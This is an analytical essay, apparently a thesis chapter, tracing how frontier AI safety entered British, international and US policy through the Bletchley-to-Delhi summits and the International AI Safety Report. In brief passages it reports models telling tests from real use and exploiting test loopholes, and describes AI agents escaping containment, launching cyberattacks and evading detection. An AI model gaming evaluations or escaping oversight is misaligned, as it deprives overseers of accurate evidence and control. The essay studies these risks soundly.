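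Seven months earlier, British ministers had described it quite differently. In their white paper of March 2023, they left particular uses of AI to existing regulators and called specific action on foundation models "premature". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how that position changed. Anderljung had helped to define "frontier AI", so the history is partly an account of how his own idea spread.

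### Three streams in the spring of 2023

ChatGPT had made AI a subject of daily conversation, but a chatbot didn't obviously threaten public safety. Two open letters in 2023 presented AI as such a threat. In March, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Ian Hogarth. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

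The May statement named a harm but left others to specify the object, the cause and the remedy. Its sponsors were what Knaggård would call problem brokers, which probably explains why company heads could sign it while still building the systems it warned about.

Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already proposed in 2021 that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. The idea of a summit was older. Ritchie and colleagues note that a House of Lords committee suggested in 2018 that Britain host one on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The idea was taken up five years later to address a different problem, much as the "garbage can" theory would predict.

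The politics stream consisted largely of Rishi Sunak's situation. When he became prime minister in October 2022, the economy was weak and Britain was looking for a role after Brexit. He also had good contacts in Silicon Valley. Britain could not match American companies or the EU's market, but it could convene a meeting without passing legislation or antagonising investors. In May 2023 the heads of the three leading laboratories told Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit. In June he announced one, saying he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

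Several people linked investors and policy researchers with the government. Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic, warned in the *Financial Times* in April about a race to "God-like AI", and two months later Sunak put him in charge of the government's taskforce. Matt Clifford, an investor who also chaired a government research agency, helped design the taskforce that spring, according to Time, and later led the summit negotiations. Whittlestone had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks. The centre says it presented "Frontier AI Regulation" to the prime minister's advisers and arranged for her to work part-time in the technology ministry before the summit.

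Critics attributed the change to effective altruism. Donors associated with the movement had funded three of the four partner organisations that the taskforce announced in September. In June, Clifford had urged attendees at an effective altruist conference to consider jobs in government. A government spokesperson disputed that the movement had influenced AI policy, and said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement".

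The denial is hard to accept if influence means supplying arguments and staff, but more plausible if it means deciding policy. The taskforce's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and security officials would have worried about cyberattacks without the effective altruism movement. Ministers also declined to regulate, although many people in the movement wanted them to. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said that groups like his had lobbied the government for years. He was not sure they had become any better at it, and thought instead that the world had got worse. In Kingdon's terms, the policy entrepreneurs were already active when changing circumstances opened the policy window.

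### From the scope paper to the Declaration

In its introduction to the summit, published in September, the UK government chose two risks to discuss. One was misuse, such as a criminal using AI to prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack, and the other was loss of control over advanced systems. It said that misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were best left to national governments and to other bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak was also pressing other countries in October to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

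*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. It keeps the organisers' definition of frontier AI almost unchanged and includes both of the risks they had identified. Like "Frontier AI Regulation", it attributes these risks partly to capabilities that are hard to predict.

The remedy was much weaker than the one in that paper. Governments agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" to test their systems, and promised to support research and build their own expertise. They required no licences, set no common threshold, and left each country to make policy according to its circumstances.

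The Declaration also covers much that the scope paper had set aside. Its first three paragraphs, before it turns to frontier AI, discuss economic development, human rights, and AI already used in housing, employment and justice. They call fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". Later passages promise help for developing countries and repeatedly defer to existing international forums.

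Nobody has published a record of which state asked for what, and Clifford declined to describe the negotiations to a parliamentary committee. He did say the place of the global south had been a major topic, because nearly all the companies able to train such models were in the United States, China or London. Some of the pressure was domestic. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations, records that people at the preparatory events raised deepfakes, lost jobs and discrimination.

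The boundary of "safety" had become less clear by the time Clifford gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, six days after the summit. In *Oral evidence* (2023), he told MPs that biased AI was a safety risk. The government's researchers had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. Yet he also listed bias and unequal economic effects among the questions on which countries still disagreed. He counted the first shared statement on what frontier AI is as an achievement, because the definition had been contentious.

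*Taking control* (2023), written by campaigners against extinction risk before the summit, counted an outcome as "adequate" only if governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause human extinction and agreed in principle to limit its growth. The Declaration does neither. Nine companies separately agreed to let governments test their next models before release, but only for the most extreme risks. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could in theory withdraw the next day. China signed the Declaration, but the hosts did not invite it to the session on testing.

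### The American objection

On the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. Quartz reported that she wanted governments to address "the full spectrum" of AI risks. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* quotes her example of an elderly patient who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked. Many civil society groups agreed with her. Most of those in London that week met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley.

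Harris disputed how broadly to define the harm, but her government had not rejected the British definition. President Biden's executive order, signed two days earlier, covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models. In London she also announced an American AI safety institute. The US government accepted frontier AI as one problem among several, while the British organisers wanted a meeting devoted to it.

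Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought the disagreement went deeper. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he describes people who feared extinction, people who thought the dangers slight, and people like himself who saw a set of separate, manageable security problems. This last group did not see AI safety as a single problem, because disinformation, job losses and military systems need different responses. Martin recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while ordinary software flaws let criminals steal data every day. He feared AI policy would repeat the mistake. His warning about priorities is reasonable, but it is little help in judging whether a particular catastrophic risk is real.

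### How much the sense of crisis changed

In *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025), Sarah Cheung of the University of Edinburgh examined how talk of "existential threats" after the release of ChatGPT affected British policy. She used a form of policy analysis that treats ideas as causes in their own right, alongside interests and institutions. She found that the UK changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity's public interest. She concluded that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct kind of power, which can reduce or worsen the technology's effects on society.

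The dates fit her account, since the government published the white paper in March and announced the summit in June. But this kind of analysis is better at showing that a new idea accompanied a change than that it caused the change. Sunak also had political reasons to want a summit, and without them the same alarm might have led only to speeches.

The change was also partial, because the government reversed its view of the problem but kept its view of regulation. Sunak said before the summit that Britain would "not rush to regulate", and his AI minister, Jonathan Berry, confirmed that no AI bill was planned for the next session of Parliament, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). In Brussels, the same chatbot and letters helped to produce binding duties. Alarm put the subject on the agenda in both places, but each government chose a remedy that suited its existing plans.

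### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two meetings on the understanding that they would be AI safety summits. The Seoul summit, in May 2024, was largely about safety. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. A larger group of ministers issued a statement on severe risks, such as AI that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. China signed neither the declaration nor the ministers' statement.

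The more important result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. The commitments define frontier AI as the British organisers had. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting out the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep its risk below that level.

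The companies kept the promise unevenly. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 developers with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten of them were among the 16 original signatories. The other six signatories had published nothing that METR counted, and xAI had published only a draft. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was honouring the commitments. No one had the power to settle the dispute, because each company chose its own thresholds and the commitments set no penalty. California later passed a law requiring developers to publish a framework, with fines for those that don't.

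France renamed the February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and focused it on investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had signed the pause letter, described it in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* as a shock to people working on AI safety. Companies and researchers presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city because the official programme had no place for them. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, which acknowledged the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not define frontier AI or mention catastrophic harm.

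Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports a common suspicion that the Americans disliked its language on diversity and inclusion. Britain's objection was at least consistent with the Bletchley summit, whose organisers had focused on security risks that the Paris text largely omitted.

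In February 2026 India held an "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi. More than 80 governments and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including Britain, China and the United States. The text is mostly about access to AI, skills and economic development, with secure and trusted AI as one of seven themes. Developers also committed there to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. These were called "frontier" commitments, with the adjective used in something like its pre-2023 sense.

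| Text | Models it singles out | Main harms | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK scope paper, September 2023 | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Misuse; loss of control | Shared understanding; safety research |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The same, plus dangerous narrow AI | The same, with bias, privacy and rights | Testing by developers; shared research |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Severe risks | Published frameworks and risk limits |
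| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | Unequal access, market concentration, effects on work and energy use | International cooperation; wider access |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | Unequal access to AI and its benefits | Voluntary cooperation; skills; shared resources |

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone's possible explanations for governments' loss of interest include elections, competing priorities and a growing sense of international competition. All of these belong to the model's politics stream. Knowledge of the risks had improved by 2025, as the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley showed, but the model suggests that this alone could not keep the window open.

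### From safety to security

British AI policy kept the same definition of its subject after the change of government in July 2024. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a plainer way of describing frontier AI. A year later, the government had not introduced these rules. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing American investment.

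Some of the same people now helped the government with a different problem, economic growth. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. In November 2024, according to the New Statesman (2026), he was the guest at the cabinet meeting where Keir Starmer's ministers, short of money, agreed on their commitment to AI. Clifford led the work on a plan to use AI for growth. What Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs commonly adapt to a new administration, and their doing so here doesn't prove that either man had changed his mind about the dangers.

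On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's documents support only part of the common interpretation of the change, which is given in the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025).

In its announcement, the government said the institute would study the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in October 2023 ministers had promised that it would examine social harms "like bias and disinformation". The institute's May 2025 research agenda still covered misuse in cyber and scientific fields and AI systems that act autonomously. It also covered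 how to keep models under control and aligned with human intentions. That July, the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at Nottingham, takes a harsher view in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to unequal outcomes and individual welfare. She argues that it now studies only security, by which she means protection against outsiders and malicious actors. She is right about the social harms, but a system can escape its operators' control without any malicious actor, and the institute still works on that risk. Kyle called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic".

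The renaming therefore brought the institute back to roughly the two risks in the scope paper of September 2023. It dropped most of the concerns that critics and other governments had added at Bletchley and kept those that safety researchers had originally raised. "Security" was an easier word to defend to the new American administration, and it had a practical meaning in 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that the British institute was the only body outside the United States given access to assess the model's safety. Within a week the institute published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. It had identified a real cyber threat, although it was set up amid the talk of catastrophe that Martin had worried in 2023 would distract governments from such threats.

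### Two appeals in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that they promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Clifford and Hogarth had brought the idea of outside testing to Bletchley, and France was now promoting it under the word "safety", which its own summit had avoided. The signatories agreed on no common limits for risk, so the Call is weaker on that point than the Seoul commitments, under which each company had to set its own limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

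Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The UN has generally defined the problem more broadly than the British organisers did. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that covers the technology's opportunities and social effects as well as its dangers, in all countries and not only those that build advanced models. Britain tried in 2023 to keep bias and unequal access separate from weapons and loss of control, but the other signatories at Bletchley did not let it. Governments negotiating the framework would have to decide again whether these issues belong in the same agreement.

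## The International AI Safety Report as an expert account of the problem

At Bletchley Park the governments also agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. They had just signed a declaration describing dangers that researchers still disputed, and they had no shared account of the evidence. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of that year's open letters on AI risk, to chair the work. His team has since produced an interim report, two full editions and two short updates of what is now called the International AI Safety Report.

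### Writers, reviewers and governments

A team of just over 30 people wrote the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. A panel nominated by governments then commented on a full draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers considered the comments but had the final say, so governments could not veto any of the text. Britain does more of the administration than any other country. Its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and the Crown holds the copyright.

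The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies. It can describe how well a safeguard works, but it cannot say whether a government should require it. The interim report of May 2024 came closest to breaking this rule. In its conclusion, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) said that the precautionary principle implied an "urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into addressing the risks.

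Seventy-five experts produced that interim report in about six months, in time for the Seoul summit. Bengio kept companies out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest, but for later editions he let them review drafts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors and came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It was already slightly out of date because its evidence ended on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he had thought out of reach until recently.

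In October 2025 the chair and lead writers explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was no longer enough. That month they published a first "key update" on what new models could do and the implications for risk. On 25 November, PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced a second, on managing the risks. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the Delhi summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

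### The object and the three groups of risk

The Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The term is close to the EU's, but the 2025 edition limits it to systems at least as capable as the most advanced at the time, which is nearly the British definition of frontier AI. The Report uses no compute threshold. It also includes some specialised scientific models, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, because researchers can adapt it to many tasks within biology. Biden's executive order set a separate compute threshold for models of this kind.

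All three editions sort the risks into the same groups:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm, such as fraud, cyberattacks or help with a biological weapon.
- Malfunctions are harms that no user intends, from false medical advice to loss of control.
- Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI across society, even if each system works as its maker intended.

The groups differ mainly in their causes. In Deborah Stone's terms, malicious use has an intentional cause and malfunctions usually have an inadvertent one. Systemic risks are harder to fit into her scheme, because thousands of employers who each automate a few jobs can together change a labour market without any of them doing anything wrong. The type of cause affects the remedy, since testing a model before release may reveal that it can help a criminal but won't show how it will affect wages.

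The 2025 edition covered 13 risks in these groups, and the 2026 edition covers eight. The new edition drops bias from the malfunctions and five of the systemic risks: the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. It keeps the labour market as a systemic risk and adds threats to human autonomy, such as people losing the habit of thinking critically. Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and to leave broader concerns to others, including a new UN panel. This extends the word "frontier", which the British government had applied to models, to risks as well.

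Because the newer edition has a narrower scope, a minister who reads only that edition will learn less about the harms AI is already known to cause, such as bias and privacy violations, for which the 2025 edition found some of the firmest evidence. The report argues for the narrower scope on the grounds that analysis helps most where scientific understanding is thinnest. It calls the difficulty that thin evidence creates for governments the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. In his foreword to the newer edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, raised fair access to computing power and data, which the narrower scope largely leaves out.

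Some computer scientists object to the breadth of the word "safety" in the Report's title. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue that safety should mean preventing unintended harm and security should mean resisting deliberate attack, because the two need different methods. For example, a checksum can detect a message that noise has corrupted, but an attacker who changes the message can recalculate the checksum. Their distinction is useful to engineers, but it leaves out some misuse. They define AI security as protecting the AI system itself, and a criminal who asks a chatbot for malware and gets it hasn't necessarily attacked the chatbot. The Report's broader use of "safety" covers that case.

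### How the evidence changed

The writers' judgements on several risks became noticeably firmer in less than two years.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity and find some flaws unaided | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software in a competition; criminals and state-linked attackers use AI |
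| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that AI helps more than the internet does | AI sometimes plans better than experts with internet access; one company raised its risk rating from low to medium | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out helping novices |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities | The same, with modest advances towards them | The same, with improvement in relevant areas such as working autonomously |
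| Labour market | Many people could lose their jobs, but new jobs may offset this | The same | No effect on overall employment; some signs of lower demand for junior workers in exposed occupations |

The evidence on cyberattacks changed most, from doubts about what AI could do to records of attackers using it. The change on biological weapons is less clear. By 2026 the main new fact was that companies could not rule out a danger, which is weaker than finding one, and the report still left open how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work holds attackers back. The first data on jobs did not support fears of a fall in overall employment.

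Much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from tests that developers run before releasing a model. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was at the time of the interim report.

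The edition's judgement on loss of control was soon outdated, notably by the breakout of two OpenAI models that July. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September said that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection. The incidents may not meet the Report's definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear way to regain it. But they make it harder to treat the risk as purely hypothetical, as the 2025 edition did.

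### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio also helped to write the EU's code of practice, which appeared between the Report's two full editions. The two texts use "systemic risk" differently. The EU uses it to mean large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the code names four such risks. The Report's 2026 edition covers all four but classifies none of them as systemic.

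| Harm | Group in the Report, 2026 | EU code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| Manipulation | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Labour market effects | Systemic risk | Not among the four |
| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic risk | Not among the four |

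Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote that they use "systemic risks" differently from EU law. Without that warning, a European official could read that the evidence on systemic risks is mostly about jobs and companionship apps, and conclude that the EU was regulating without evidence. Someone who hears that European law now makes companies reduce systemic risks could just as easily assume that the law protects jobs. But the duties apply to the makers of a few models, who could do little about employment.

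### Do the contributors form an epistemic community?

According to Haas, members of an epistemic community share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. The Report's contributors only partly meet these conditions.

The values they claim to share are very general. In the 2025 edition they wrote that they all thought constructive discussion of AI was necessary for people to benefit from it safely, a statement almost anyone could accept. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book on AI hype. His co-author, Sayash Kapoor, contributed to the section on models that anyone can download. In Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, he describes the contributors as having "wildly different opinions" and says that even setting out where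 experts disagree is helpful.

Experts agree more about the causes of risk than about where they lead. They accept that developers understand little of how their models work inside, that competition can lead companies to neglect safety, and that some risks can emerge suddenly. But according to Bengio, some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The interim report attributed such disagreements partly to different expectations about how fast AI would improve, and partly to different expectations about how well society would respond, a question computer science can't settle.

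Bengio and the secretariat sought consensus on the panel for the interim report, and members who still disagreed could add a dissenting note at the end. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He found the tone "excessively negative" and thought policymakers might discount the report as a result. He also asked for more on education, democracy and human rights, and called the lack of human-rights assessments a significant omission. The later editions have no section for dissent and record disagreement in the body of the text, usually without names, so readers can see what the dispute is about but not which government's nominee took which side. The 2026 edition moved further away from what Seoighe had asked for.

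The contributors have published standards for evidence. A good source should make an original contribution, discuss existing research, answer objections, describe its methods and their limits, and have been influential among scientists. An asterisk in the interim report's bibliography marks work by AI companies. These standards help to identify careful papers, but they can't establish whether a forecast about a future model is right. The contributors have come closer to a shared test for openly downloadable models, which they judge by "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what already exists. Kapoor gives the example of a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used a chatbot in 2023 to show how someone might make a biological weapon. All the information was also on Wikipedia, so the exercise revealed little about the danger of the chatbot itself.

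The Report deliberately has no policy aim, but many of its contributors have their own. Bengio, its chair, urged the Security Council to act now. He has to keep this advocacy separate from his work on the Report, and readers can check whether he does because the text is public and people who disagree with him have reviewed it. The contributors as a group are too varied to be an epistemic community as Haas defined it, though the safety researchers among them fit his definition better.

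### The charge of insularity

In April 2024, a month before the interim report, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of those researchers in the journal *First Monday*. They called AI safety an epistemic community, but their definition was looser than Haas's and required only clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions to learn how people turn moral convictions about humanity's future into technical work and policy advice.

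They argue, in effect, that the community is insular. A student might join a campus group, read the recommended books, take career advice from people in the same community, get a job at an AI company, and then write papers that other members read and cite. Donors who share the community's concerns pay for much of this, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did in 2022 before it collapsed. Each activity strengthens the others, so members may come to think their beliefs are better supported than they are.

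The study is good evidence that such a network exists and recruits effectively, but weaker evidence that the network's conclusions are wrong, since a close community can also be right. Ahmed and colleagues looked where insularity was most likely to show and largely left out parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, so they can't say whether safety researchers are more inward-looking than others. The study drew little direct reply. On one of the community's own forums, a reader complained that the introduction was hard to read and its main point was unclear.

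The Report's list of contributors is better evidence against the charge, but it is mixed. Economists, critics of AI hype and human-rights specialists all contributed. Yet the 2026 edition's writers include staff of Epoch AI, Apollo Research and GovAI, and its informal reviewers include Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage, Jess Whittlestone and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, all of whom had helped to bring frontier AI into policy. The rule that a source should be influential among scientists could also favour papers that a close network cites often.

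### What government backing means

People often compare the Report with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also avoids recommending policies. Governments play a very different role in the IPCC, however. Scientists write its long reports, but delegates from its member governments must agree by consensus on every line of the summary for policymakers. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts their findings. When approving one summary in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income.

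Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments delete inconvenient facts. But a government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the result. Bengio's procedure lets his team publish quickly and write what it thinks the evidence supports, but no government has accepted the findings.

When press releases say that over 30 countries and international organisations back the 2026 edition, they mean that these bodies nominated someone to the panel. The panel gave technical feedback only. The list has 29 countries, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN:

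- in Europe, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom;
- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea;
- in the Middle East, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
- in Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda;
- in the Americas, Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico.

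The United States is the only country to have left the panel between the two editions. Its nominee in 2025 was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the new edition, though American researchers still wrote and reviewed much of the text. Under Bengio's rules, a hostile government could only withdraw its name, whereas the IPCC's rules would have let it stay and fight over the wording.

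### Where the Report has been used

The clearest official use is in California. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report borrowed the three groups of risk from the International AI Safety Report, which one of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, had worked on since the interim edition. Legislators then drew on the experts' advice for SB 53. The law doesn't use the three groups, so the International AI Safety Report may have informed the people who shaped the law more than it affected the text.

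Other signs of official acceptance are weaker. *International AI safety report 2026*, a page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the new edition and names Liming Zhu as Australia's panel member, but does not commit the government to anything. China Daily covered the edition's release, which shows attention in the Chinese press but not official acceptance.

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published its own assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which lists five areas of risk: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, gradual effects on society, and catastrophic or existential risk. It puts loss of control under the last of these, not under malfunctions. Its three leaders included Zeng Yi, China's nominee to Bengio's panel in 2025, and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Malcolm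 Murray, who led a chapter of the 2026 Report, also contributed. People who worked on both projects evidently carried ideas between them, though the Chinese-led group classified the risks in its own way and said that it spoke for no country.

### A second scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may eventually have a stronger claim to define the problem. Common Dreams traces the panel to a 2024 report by advisers to António Guterres. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, just before a meeting in Geneva. According to Brookings, the UN convened all 193 member states for that meeting.

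Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, among them the economy, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety. Bengio's team had dropped several of these, so the two bodies could divide the work, with Bengio's team covering the frontier and the UN panel covering everything. Britain wanted a similar division at Bletchley.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and some of the Report's ideas appear in the panel's work. Its press release repeats the evidence dilemma, but the passage quoted by Xinhua mentions only the danger of waiting too long, not that of acting too soon. Bengio said there that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, gave a different cause, warning that "the forces driving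 AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". If Bengio is right, the remedy begins with better ways to test and control AI systems, whereas Ressa's account raises questions about who owns the technology and what they want from it.

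## What the 2025 United States policy reversal removed and what it kept

The US administration spent much of 2025 cancelling its predecessor's AI policies, and then declined to back the 2026 edition of Bengio's report. It kept more of its predecessor's description of the problem than its speeches suggested, but very few of the obligations on companies that were based on that description.

### What the administration cancelled

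President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revoking order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), cancelled 78 Biden-era actions. Its preamble criticises diversity programmes, immigration policy and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI. The revocation ended developers' duty to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, how they were protecting it and how it had performed in safety tests.

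Revoking Biden's order did not automatically undo the guidelines agencies had issued, the offices they had opened or the agreements they had signed in response to it. Three days later, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance", so officials could judge each guideline or office separately. The only fault in AI systems that the new order mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

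Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips worldwide. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, the rule also covered the weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objects that the rule burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier, but it does not argue that models above the threshold are harmless.

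The formal repeal took much longer. Commerce sent a final rule to White House reviewers on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its published agenda, the department had referred to rescinding only "portions" of the framework. A former official told Reuters (Freifeld, 2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration. People who knew the draft thought it looked burdensome too. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* notes that the draft never reached the Federal Register, so withdrawing it changed no threshold and cancelled no licence. In March 2026 the federal control on model weights was therefore still in place but unenforced.

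The word "safety" disappeared more gradually. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to the AI Safety Institute's outside research partners had dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request for work on reducing ideological bias. The word "safety" was removed from the institute's name in June 2025 and from the name of its consortium of companies and universities in May 2026.

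### Vance's argument in Paris

The best-known line of Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), is that the AI future is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The surrounding argument was mostly about who gains from regulation. In *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, Vance (2025) said that restricting AI just as it was taking off would paralyse a promising technology and give an unfair advantage to the companies already leading it. He suggested that when a very large firm asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the firm.

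He took his examples of harmful regulation from Europe. Small companies, he said, faced endless legal costs under EU privacy law, and some simply blocked European users. The Digital Services Act made platforms police "so-called misinformation", which he regarded as censorship. He saw the real obstacles to AI as physical, above all shortages of reliable power and chip factories. He promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would help workers instead of replacing them.

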